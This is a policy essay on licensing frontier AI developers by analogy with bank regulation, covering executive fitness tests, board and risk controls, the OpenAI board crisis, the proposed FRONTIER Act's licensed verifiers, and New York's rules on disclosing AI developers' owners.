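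The Senior Managers and Certification Regime replaced the old system for banks in 2016. It is run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. A bank needs their approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk. It also submits a statement of the person's responsibilities and keeps a map of who is responsible for what. The bank itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit and proper.

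If a bank breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who ignored a clear warning about weak controls would risk a penalty, while one who paid to fix the controls and checked that the fixes worked would have a good defence.

Jes Staley would have passed almost any test of experience. He had spent three decades at JPMorgan before Barclays made him chief executive in 2015. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 for his response to a whistleblower's letter, but he kept his job. Barclays later told the FCA, in a letter Staley approved, that he had not been close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and that their last contact was well before he joined the bank. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) describes emails in which Staley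 called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends. The two were also in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment.

The FCA decided in 2023 to ban Staley from senior posts. It found that he had breached three conduct rules, which Outer Temple Chambers list as the duties to act with integrity, to be open and cooperative with regulators, and to tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to such decisions, upheld the ban. It cut the proposed fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had withheld deferred shares that Staley might otherwise have received.

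A CV would not have revealed this problem. The FCA needed hundreds of emails to prove it, and the ban became final more than three years after Staley left Barclays. Still, the FCA could show that a particular statement was misleading, which is easier than showing that someone has poor judgment. An AI authority would depend heavily on what executives told it, so a strict duty of candour might be more useful than an interview about character.

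Britain is reducing the number of people its regulators vet. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove the certification rules from legislation and to let firms assess and appoint some senior managers themselves, only notifying the regulators. Those managers would keep the same personal duties. Most firms that responded to the consultation supported the changes, and several said the annual certificate had become a formality. A minority worried that firms would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from their parent companies. Lawyers raised a similar concern in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

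Since April, someone covering a senior post has been able to stay in it while the regulators decide, provided the firm applies for approval within 12 weeks, according to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Previously the firm had to obtain approval within that time. In October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA expects to save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The government's broader changes need legislation, and the bill was still before the House of Commons on November 27, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page.

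These reforms are a good reason for an AI authority not to certify thousands of engineers, but a weaker reason not to vet a few leaders. If ten frontier developers each had 15 posts that needed approval, the authority would have to assess only 150 people.

Speed would be a bigger difficulty. The FCA's latest quarterly figures (2026) show that it decided 94.7% of senior manager applications within two months, which is quick for a bank but slow for an AI company in a crisis. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in the five days after its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A British-style rule would let an interim leader start at once, but an unvetted person could then run the company for several months. The authority could allow this but reserve some decisions, such as starting an unusually large training run, for people it had already approved.

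### Which AI executives to vet, and for what

An AI developer's board, chief executive and chief financial officer would need approval, as they do at a bank. So would the heads of safety and information security, and anyone who can start a major training run, release a model or deploy one internally. The law would have to define these roles by what the person can decide, because titles are a poor guide. A chief scientist may direct all research at one company and only advise at another. The same problem arises in banks, and HFW reports that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority is extending its approval requirement to controllers and their representatives who strongly influence a bank's daily management, whatever the group structure.

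Each developer could also file a statement of its senior executives' responsibilities, so that if somebody stole a model's weights, the authority would know whose precautions to examine. But the authority would struggle at first to judge whether those precautions were reasonable. Bank regulators can compare a bank's precautions with decades of past cases and established practice, whereas an AI authority might have little beyond the developer's own safety framework and what its few competitors do.

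If AI regulators copied the banking rules, the experience requirement would fail most obviously. Nobody has ten years' experience of training today's leading models, because the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, dates from 2017. A shorter requirement would favour people who have worked at a handful of companies, which is why the objection that fitness tests protect insiders is a serious one. Regulators might find it harder to approve the leaders of a new company with an unusual approach to safety than those of a careless but familiar rival.

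The authority could reduce the bias by asking for different experience for different posts. For a head of security, years spent protecting military networks may be better preparation than years at an AI company. A board member might come from aviation, drug safety or academic research and learn the basics of machine learning on the job. The head of research would still need to have trained large models, and most people who have done that are insiders. The authority should also count time at a badly run company against an executive who helped to run it badly. The ECB can do this because other authorities have made formal findings about banks. There are far fewer official findings about AI companies, so an executive's past may look clean only because no regulator examined it.

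Shareholdings need a different approach too. The ECB's 1% threshold would miss some very large interests, since 0.5% of a developer worth $200 billion is $1 billion. More fundamentally, the ECB defines a conflict as one between the director's interests and the bank's. An AI executive whose shares will rise if a model is released early may have the same commercial interest as the company. The conflict is with the public, which bears much of the risk if the model is unsafe. An AI authority would therefore have to ask whether a person's wealth gives them a reason to neglect safety, as well as whether it conflicts with the company's interests.

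A regulator could require that some directors have no financial interest in the company's value and that one of them, or a safety officer with fixed pay, can delay a release. It could not sensibly ban all directors and executives from holding equity, because AI companies pay many of their senior staff in shares and founders often own large stakes. Making executives wait longer before they can sell their shares would also help, provided the company could withhold the shares after misconduct, as Barclays did with those of its former chief executive, Jes Staley.

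### A hypothetical applicant

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion wants to promote its chief technology officer to chief executive. She has worked on large models for eight years and has managed a research division of 300 people for the past four. She owns 0.8% of the company and 3% of a start-up that sells it training data. She is a non-executive director of three companies (the start-up, a robotics firm and a listed software company) and a trustee of a charity. A former employer is suing her, alleging that she took confidential research when she left.

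Under the ECB's figures, she falls two years short of the presumption of sufficient experience, so the company would have to make a case for her. She has a strong record of running large training projects, but she has never been responsible for a whole company, and officials would want to know how she would handle matters outside research. They might ask in an interview what she would do if a worrying test result arrived the night before a launch. She could learn the legal duties of a chief executive through training. But if she knew little about security, the Flowers case suggests that the authority should not treat a knowledgeable deputy as sufficient.

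The lawsuit is relevant to her reputation because a chief executive has to guard the company's own secrets. It is at an early stage and no court has found anything against her, so it would not justify a refusal by itself. She would have to provide the court papers and report each development. A finding that she had copied the files, or evidence that she had hidden the case from the authority, would trigger a reassessment.

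Her 3% stake in the start-up is a material conflict, since she could steer contracts towards it. She could sell the stake or leave decisions about the start-up's contracts to others. Her 0.8% stake in the developer is below the ECB's threshold but is worth $1.6 billion. A chief executive cannot stay out of every decision that affects the share price, so the authority might require that someone without shares have the power to stop a release. To judge her independence of mind, it could ask for examples of popular projects she opposed and check them with former colleagues.

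As chief executive, she would hold one executive post and three non-executive ones, one more than the EU limit allows. Her charity post does not count towards the limit. Leaving the start-up's board would bring her within the limit and weaken her tie to a supplier. The authority would still ask whether the two remaining boards left her enough time for what should be a full-time job.

The authority also has to consider the board as a whole. Suppose a candidate with machine-learning expertise sits on a start-up's board and owns a stake in the start-up. The board she would join already includes two machine-learning researchers but nobody who has run information security, and her appointment would not fill that gap. Neither would rejecting her, so the authority would do better to make the company recruit a director with a security background. It could then approve her on condition that she leaves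 the start-up's board and sells her stake within six months.

She might do all of this and still run an unsafe company. Honest, well-qualified people can underestimate a danger that nobody yet understands, or rush a release to beat a competitor, and refining the five criteria would not remove that risk. Vetting can exclude some people who have misled regulators or who know too little to question their staff. The British duty of reasonable steps goes further and gives an honest executive a personal reason to act on warnings, although it may also encourage executives to collect paperwork that will look good later. Neither would help much if she could ignore her board, so the authority would also have to find out whether the directors could and would overrule her.

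## Judging the board and internal controls

Suitable directors may still fail to keep a chief executive in check, so bank supervisors also look at what powers the board has, who supplies its information, and whether anyone in the bank has the standing to object to a risky plan. An AI authority could examine the same things in a frontier developer, though evidence from banks suggests that some matter much more than others.

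### The controls a supervisor looks for

Nearly every board can legally dismiss the chief executive, but bank supervisors want to know whether the directors would do it. They read the minutes for proposals the board rejected or sent back, and they are wary of a board whose members mostly work for the bank or owe their seats to the chief executive. An AI authority could expect a developer's board to approve its largest training runs and riskiest releases in advance, and could then ask when the board last delayed one and why.

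Boards leave much of their detailed work to committees. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required listed American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have separate audit and risk committees, according to *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2023). A 2018 law raised the threshold for a risk committee to $50 billion. The audit committee oversees the accounts, while the risk committee checks whether the bank measures its risks properly and stays within the limits the board has set. A frontier developer needs a risk committee because its accounts don't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A small bank that mostly makes ordinary loans may not need one, because its accounts already show most of what could go wrong.

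The chief risk officer runs the staff who measure risk across a bank. Under the Dodd-Frank rules, the officer reports to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and so can warn the directors even when the chief executive does not want to hear it. This protection is weak if the chief executive can dismiss the officer or set the officer's bonus. At an AI developer, the equivalent officer should not earn more when a model is released on time.

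Banks also separate the people who take risks from the people who check those risks. Traders, for example, cannot set the limits on their own trades. This separation is harder at an AI developer, since the researchers who build a safeguard may be the only people who know how to test it. A safety team may also depend on the research division for computing time, so the division could prevent an inconvenient test by withholding that time. The authority could ask who allocates computing time and whether the safety team has a reserved share.

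The most useful question may be who has the authority to stop each activity. A developer should be able to name the person who can halt a training run, block the internal use of a model, delay a release or shut off a model already on sale, and say what happens if the chief executive disagrees. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one, so halting a run mainly wastes time on expensive hardware. Publishing a model's weights, however, is irreversible, which is a good reason to require the risk officer's consent beforehand. Since 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay releases over safety concerns. A supervisor would want to know what information that committee receives, and how long before a launch.

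### Three lines of defence

*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how an AI company could assign these roles by adapting a model that many banks use. The first line is the research and product teams, which create the risks and have to manage them day to day. The second is a risk function, probably under a chief risk officer, that advises those teams and challenges their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. Schuett argues that the model would expose risks that nobody had taken responsibility for and help directors oversee management.

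*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2024) focuses on the third line. Internal auditors are employees, but they are independent of senior management and usually report to the board's audit committee. They could find risk controls that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture than executives provide, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett also notes that audits slow the company down, that senior managers may gain influence over the auditors, and that the auditors may not know enough to recognise a bad practice.

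An internal auditor could, for instance, choose a model that the company released six months ago and compare its records with the company's safety framework. The auditor would check whether staff ran every test the framework required, whether they tested the final version of the model or an earlier one, and whether the person who approved the release saw the results first. These checks do not require the auditor to decide whether the model was dangerous, so they suit an authority that does not want to rely on evaluation results.

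The three lines have a mixed reputation in banking. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that they had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by relying on a junior safety manager to stop its most famous researcher's work.

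### Evidence from the financial crisis

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), the best-known study of bank risk controls, also focused on status. It examined 72 listed American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and combined six facts about each into an index. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the risk committee had financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average.

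Ellul and Yerramilli focused mainly on tail risk, which they measured as the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the statistical model. These effects are modest, since even the largest estimate would reduce the average loss on those worst days only from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

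It is also uncertain how much of the difference the controls caused. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference in culture, and the association remained. But they found that the banks with the largest extreme losses during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker controls than other banks in later years and did not strengthen them faster. This suggests that a bank's underlying attitude to risk shapes its controls and is slow to change. They think both explanations are probably true and very difficult to separate.

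Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. This matters for licensing because a supervisor who checked only whether the post existed would have passed every bank in the sample just before the worst crisis in decades. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of the banks.

Directors' expertise has a worse record. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. Those banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. In a 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues reported that the association with poor crisis returns was stronger at larger banks. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of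 Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009 and found that more expertise was associated with more risk and no better performance. Banks that wanted to take risks may have recruited experts to help them, so these studies do not prove that the experts caused these outcomes.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe*, compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose boards scored well on conventional measures of serving shareholders had significantly lower returns than other banks, and they had been no less risky before the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli likewise found no association between tail risk and a standard index of how well a company protects shareholders' rights.

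These results make sense given who bears the losses. A bank's shareholders keep the profits if a gamble succeeds but can lose only their investment if it fails, and depositors, insurance funds or taxpayers bear the rest. Directors who serve shareholders faithfully may therefore accept a great deal of risk, and directors who understand finance may be better at finding profitable risks. A risk officer's job is instead to identify dangers and enforce limits. Independent risk control therefore has better support than either alternative, although the evidence is still mostly correlational.

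Frontier developers have much the same problem, because a catastrophe could cost the public far more than the company is worth. An authority should probably give more weight to the rank and independence of the person who can object to a release than to the number of machine-learning researchers on the board. It should not conclude that ignorance is safer, because expertise may be most useful in the people who check risks. Financial experience on the risk committee raises the score in Ellul and Yerramilli's index, and the case of Paul Flowers showed what a bank chair without such experience could miss.

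### Whether the law can create good controls

The banks in these studies mostly chose their own controls. A licensing authority would be imposing them, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

Dodd-Frank created something close to an experiment by requiring risk committees only at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and chief risk officers only at those with more than $50 billion. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) found that neither requirement had a causal effect on risk at banks near the thresholds. Risk fell after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons. The finding is weaker for chief risk officers because, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues explained in a 2023 summary, too few banks had assets near $50 billion for one of their two statistical methods to work. Comparing banks with around $10 billion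 in assets also reveals little about the largest banks, whose risks are more complex.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes banks that set up a risk committee because the law required it from banks that already had one by choice. Banks that were required to set one up did not become less risky. Those that already had one were less risky by some measures, especially when committee members knew more about risk management. The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees and concluded that the committees actively monitored management rather than simply approving its proposals. However, tasks required by regulators took up much of the committees' time, leaving less for monitoring.

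A somewhat more hopeful result comes from *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies after regulators raised their standards. Banks whose boards adopted risk appetite practices, which include stating how much risk the board will accept, had lower tail risk and better performance. This too is an association, and better-run banks may have adopted the practices more readily.

An AI authority would learn very little by only requiring a risk committee and a chief risk officer, because every developer would soon have both. It would learn more by asking for the last five occasions on which the risk officer objected to something and finding out what happened each time. An officer who never objected may have had nothing to object to, but the authority would have good reason to interview the officer's staff. The authority should also keep its own paperwork short so that the committee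 doesn't spend its meetings preparing for the next visit.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's formal structure appeared to give its board considerable power. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, half of its directors were not employees, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors, who did not need anyone else's consent, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

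Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, at a company valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt. Altman was back by November 22, and of the four directors who had voted against him only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

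The directors had the legal authority to remove the chief executive, but they could not make the decision last without the support of the staff who built the models and the partner that supplied the computing power. They also had little independent information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter. The directors had neither prepared a successor whom the staff would accept nor given employees a detailed explanation.

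A law firm later reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the episode does not show that investors and staff overrode a safety decision. The employees may also have been right that the board was making a mistake. A licensing authority should want a board that can make a cautious decision without being forced out within a week, but others should still be able to resist the board.

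Officials could test for that by asking a developer to rehearse a refusal by its board. Suppose the board cancels a release worth billions of dollars and the chief executive threatens to resign. Who takes over, and has the authority already approved that person? Can the main cloud provider cut off the company's computing power, or hire its researchers? Would employees lose a chance to sell their shares? Officials would learn more from the answers than from the company's bylaws. It would also help if the board had milder powers that it used routinely, such as delaying a launch for a month or ordering an investigation, because a board whose only real power is dismissal will usually wait too long to use it.

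### Audits and licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for checking a developer's internal controls is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. It takes up the idea of licensed verifiers from the June discussion draft but reserves them for the largest companies. The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heavier duties depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates:

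| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside review | Annual audit | Annual audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Minimum frequency of reports | Yearly | Yearly from the auditor, every six months from the verifier |

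A company has to exceed both financial thresholds to enter a category. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That could become a problem for the computing threshold, since developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) put the improvement at about 400% a year.

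The annual auditor would mainly check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would also have to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for the framework. An auditor could therefore criticise a company whose head of safety had a senior title but no power to delay anything. The developer would have to give the auditor access to staff and unredacted records, and could not make payment depend on the findings. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

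Licensed verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would go further and judge whether a very large developer's framework and governance were good enough. Their work would cover models that the developer used only internally. Each report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so executives could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate. If the verifier concluded that new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report again within seven days.

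The standard is demanding because a verifier would have to decide whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A verifier could not make that judgement from an organisation chart, so it would probably combine its view of the company's governance with evaluation results. A reader might then struggle to tell which had decided the matter.

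The bill requires the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if the plan it submitted to get the licence was materially misleading, or if it departed from that plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. The department must also revoke the licence if the verifier is no longer independent of the AI industry, if new technology has made its methods obsolete, or if it has neglected its duties under the Act. The last ground is that a model it verified failed to meet the standard for catastrophic risk, unless the verifier can show that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

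That defence gives verifiers a strong reason to report every weakness they find, and perhaps some trivial ones. It partly offsets the temptation, which Coglianese and Lazer warned about, to please the company that pays them. Verifiers would otherwise face little legal risk, since people harmed by a model could sue them only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Ball's own proposal gives the legal protection to developers instead. Those who volunteered for certification by government-authorised private bodies could not be sued in tort when customers misused their models.

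The bill does not require a developer to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer, which seems sensible after Dodd-Frank. Its weakness is in how it handles a bad report. A very large developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, withholding records or misrepresenting its response. The verification provisions contain no equivalent penalty for a developer that has poor governance and admits it, although Commerce Department regulations would specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. The department could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a weak board will rarely create a risk that severe and immediate.

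The bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* page. House committees had approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would also override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for AI developers, according to BillTrack50, so it could displace parts of California's law as well as add to it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

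## Vetting owners and controllers

A board that can overrule its chief executive may still answer to an owner who can replace the directors. Bank supervisors therefore also vet controllers, the people or bodies with enough shares, votes or appointment rights to direct a firm's decisions. From January 1, 2027, New York will require large AI developers to name their main owners, but it will not require those owners to be approved.

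### Why bank law vets owners

Whoever controls a bank can have it lend depositors' money to his own businesses and can push aside managers who object. Until the late 1970s, American regulators had little power to keep out people likely to do this. *Acquisition of Control of a State Member Bank, Bank Holding Company* (Greenlee and Knestout, 2019) explains that companies needed approval to buy a bank but individuals did not. From 1964 a bank's chief executive had to report a change of control promptly, so regulators learned who the new owner was but could not block the sale.

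Speculators took advantage of this in what became known as the Texas rent-a-bank scheme. They bought banks with borrowed money, sometimes with no down payment, and several of the banks failed. A House of Representatives report criticized the trading of banks "like used cars". Congress was also worried about foreign buyers, especially once Franklin National Bank had collapsed soon after Michele Sindona took control of it. Sindona, an Italian financier, later faced criminal charges in Italy and the United States. The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 let regulators refuse a buyer.

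The controller of a frontier developer could order it to release a model early, take computing power away from safety research, or pass a copy of the model's weights to another of the controller's companies. The authority could prohibit some of these actions for all owners. Bank regulators, for example, limit loans to a bank's insiders, and the Federal Reserve has proposed the first comprehensive update of its limits since 1979, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). An AI authority could likewise bar owners from obtaining weights without the consent of the head of security, but it would still need to assess whether an owner was likely to follow the rule.

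### The American and European tests

Under the 1978 Act, a buyer must give the bank's regulator at least 60 days' notice before taking control. Control means the power to direct the bank's management or policies, or to vote 25% or more of any class of its voting shares. The FDIC's *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019), a staff manual from the agency that insures American bank deposits, explains that officials presume a buyer has control at 10% of a class of voting shares if the bank has registered its shares under federal securities law, or if nobody else holds a larger percentage of that class. The buyer can try to rebut the presumption.

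Buyers cannot easily avoid these thresholds by dividing up their shares. Officials combine the holdings of people who act in concert, even without an explicit agreement, and presume that close relatives are acting in concert. They also presume that options and convertible securities count as voting shares. Someone who buys a defaulted loan secured by a controlling block of shares must also give notice.

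The buyer of a bank submits fingerprints, a personal history, a financial statement, the source of the purchase money and any plans for major changes at the bank. The FDIC can refuse a buyer whose competence, experience or integrity makes the purchase contrary to the interests of depositors or the public. It can also refuse because of weak finances, harm to competition or missing information. In *Peder B. Sletteland v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1991), the D.C. Circuit wrote that regulators could act on the potential for future problems. An AI authority would need the same latitude because it could not wait for an owner to cause a catastrophe, but that discretion could also help a government keep out owners it disliked. When it refuses a buyer, the FDIC has to give its reasons, and the buyer can appeal.

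Officials can extend the 60 days to as many as 180, but if they miss the deadline the purchase can go ahead. Since 2006 they have also been able to take longer to study the buyer's business plan, and to refuse a purchase because the bank's prospects are poor. One reason for the change was that investors were buying "stripped charters", banks with deposit insurance but almost no business, instead of applying for a new charter. Someone could get an AI licence the same way, by buying a licensed developer that had stopped training models. The authority should therefore treat a complete change of business as a new application.

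The European Union's rules start at a lower level of ownership. A buyer needs clearance for a qualifying holding, which is at least 10% of a bank's capital or votes, or any smaller stake that allows significant influence over its management. The buyer needs clearance again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%, or making the bank a subsidiary. Officials assess the buyer's reputation and finances, the people the buyer would put in charge, whether the bank could still meet its regulatory requirements, and any suspicion of money laundering. In the euro area, the European Central Bank decides, normally within 60 working days. National law must also let authorities act against an owner whose influence is likely to harm the bank's prudent management, for instance by suspending the owner's votes.

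### Control without a majority

A shareholder with 15% of the votes may have little say at one bank but dominate another that depends on it for business. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) addresses this problem by setting out when officials will presume that a company investing in a bank has a "controlling influence" over it. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* explains that the more votes an investor has, the fewer other ties it can have to the bank without triggering the presumption.

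The more votes an investor holds in a bank, the less business it can do with the bank before the Federal Reserve presumes control. An investor with at least 5% of a class of voting shares is presumed to have control if its business with the bank makes up at least 10% of the bank's annual revenue or expenses. That threshold drops to 5% for an investor with 10% of the votes and to 2% for one with 15%. Similar limits apply to the number of directors an investor can choose. An investor can contest the presumption by arguing that it has no real influence.

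The rule is more lenient about threats. Reg Report's *Final rule codifies presumptions used by Fed to determine bank control* (2020) notes that the Federal Reserve used to raise concerns when an investor with 10% of a class of votes threatened to sell its stake unless the bank did as it asked. Under the final rule, such a threat does not create a presumption of control. That would be a poor model for AI, since a developer that needs billions of dollars for its next training run may give in to an investor who threatens to withhold money.

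Large investment funds can cross an ownership threshold without wanting to run the company. Sullivan & Cromwell describe a proposal to exempt the companies that eligible fund groups invest in from one presumption of control in the insider-lending rules. An AI authority could reasonably make a similar exception for index funds if they gave up any role in choosing directors or influencing releases.

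### New York's ownership disclosures

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, part of the RAISE Act, applies to large frontier developers, which Davis Polk (2026) describes as companies with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars such a company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any other important detail changes.

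A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A public company, or one with a public parent, must list only current owners of 50% or more and need not list past owners. The statement also includes the company's names, addresses and three contacts, but not its directors.

Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, part of the state's Department of Financial Services. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that DIGIT's first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

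The requirement resembles a licence because a developer cannot operate without a current filing, and DIGIT can fine one that does. But section 1428 sets no standard for owners. A convicted fraudster could own 40% of a developer, and the company would comply by naming him accurately and paying its share of DIGIT's costs. The department already vets people who want to buy state-chartered banks, but it has no authority to vet the owners of AI developers in the same way.

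DIGIT can ask for more information in the statement, perhaps including the source of an owner's money. *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) also lets DIGIT consider further reporting and publication requirements. Neither power appears to let DIGIT reject an owner. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the law does not expressly require it to publish their owners' names.

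The disclosures could still be useful, because officials would know whom to question after an incident and the five-year list could reveal a founder who had sold their stake just before an investigation. California's law requires no such filing, as Davis Polk points out. But New York's arrangement resembles the one American banks had between 1964 and 1978.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on audits and licensed verifiers, would impose most of the same requirements nationally. The House text uses the same 5% and 50% thresholds and the same five-year list for private companies. Developers would file with the Commerce Department and renew every year instead of every two. The bill would also cover some companies with too little revenue to fall under New York's law but, like that law, it contains no test for refusing an owner.

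Governments can already block some purchases on other grounds. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign deals for threats to national security, and the president can block them. Britain requires advance clearance for many purchases of more than 25% of an AI company, including those by British buyers. These reviews could stop a hostile state from buying a developer, but they are not designed to assess whether a domestic buyer would respect the developer's safety rules.

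### How a stock market listing changes the picture

Suppose four investors hold 30%, 12%, 6% and 4% of a private developer with one class of voting shares, and thousands of employees and small investors own the rest. The developer then lists its shares on a stock exchange without issuing new ones. The table shows what New York would learn, what the public would learn from securities filings, and how the FDIC would treat someone buying each stake if the developer were a bank.

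| Stake | New York list before listing | New York list after listing | Securities disclosure after listing | US bank test before listing | US bank test after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | No | Yes | Control | Control |
| 12% | Yes | No | Yes | No presumption | Presumed control |
| 6% | Yes | No | Yes | No presumption | No presumption |
| 4% | No | No | Usually no | No presumption | No presumption |

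All three names drop off New York's list, although nobody has sold a share. Federal securities law still makes much of this information public, because investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose their holdings, and the company's annual proxy statement lists them. The 4% holder would normally appear in securities filings only if it were a director, a senior executive or a large investment manager that reports its portfolio every quarter. These filings would not replace the five-year list of the private company's former owners.

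Under the bank test, by contrast, listing the company brings more shareholders under review. Before the listing, the presumption does not apply to the 12% holder because somebody else owns 30% and the shares are unregistered. Listing the company means registering the shares, so a buyer of the 12% stake would then need to give notice. If the 6% and 4% holders agreed to vote together, they too would reach 10%. Under the European rules the 12% stake would need clearance both before and after the listing.

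A real listing would usually also involve new shares. If the developer issued 25% more shares and these investors bought none of them, their stakes would shrink to 24%, 9.6%, 4.8% and 3.2%. The third investor would then fall below the securities threshold too. The largest investor would drop below 25%, but the FDIC would still presume control because that investor would hold more than 10% of a registered class.

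New York may have set its 50% threshold to avoid duplicating securities filings. A licensing regime would do better to use 10% for both public and private companies and to let listed companies submit their securities filings as evidence.

### Who controls the leading developers

For OpenAI, the bank tests identify controllers better than a list of shareholders does. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so both percentages have probably fallen. But the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, which would make it a controller under the American test even if it owned only 1%. An authority would therefore have to vet the foundation's directors. It could not treat them as an independent check on the company's board, because most of them sat on both boards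 after the reorganisation.

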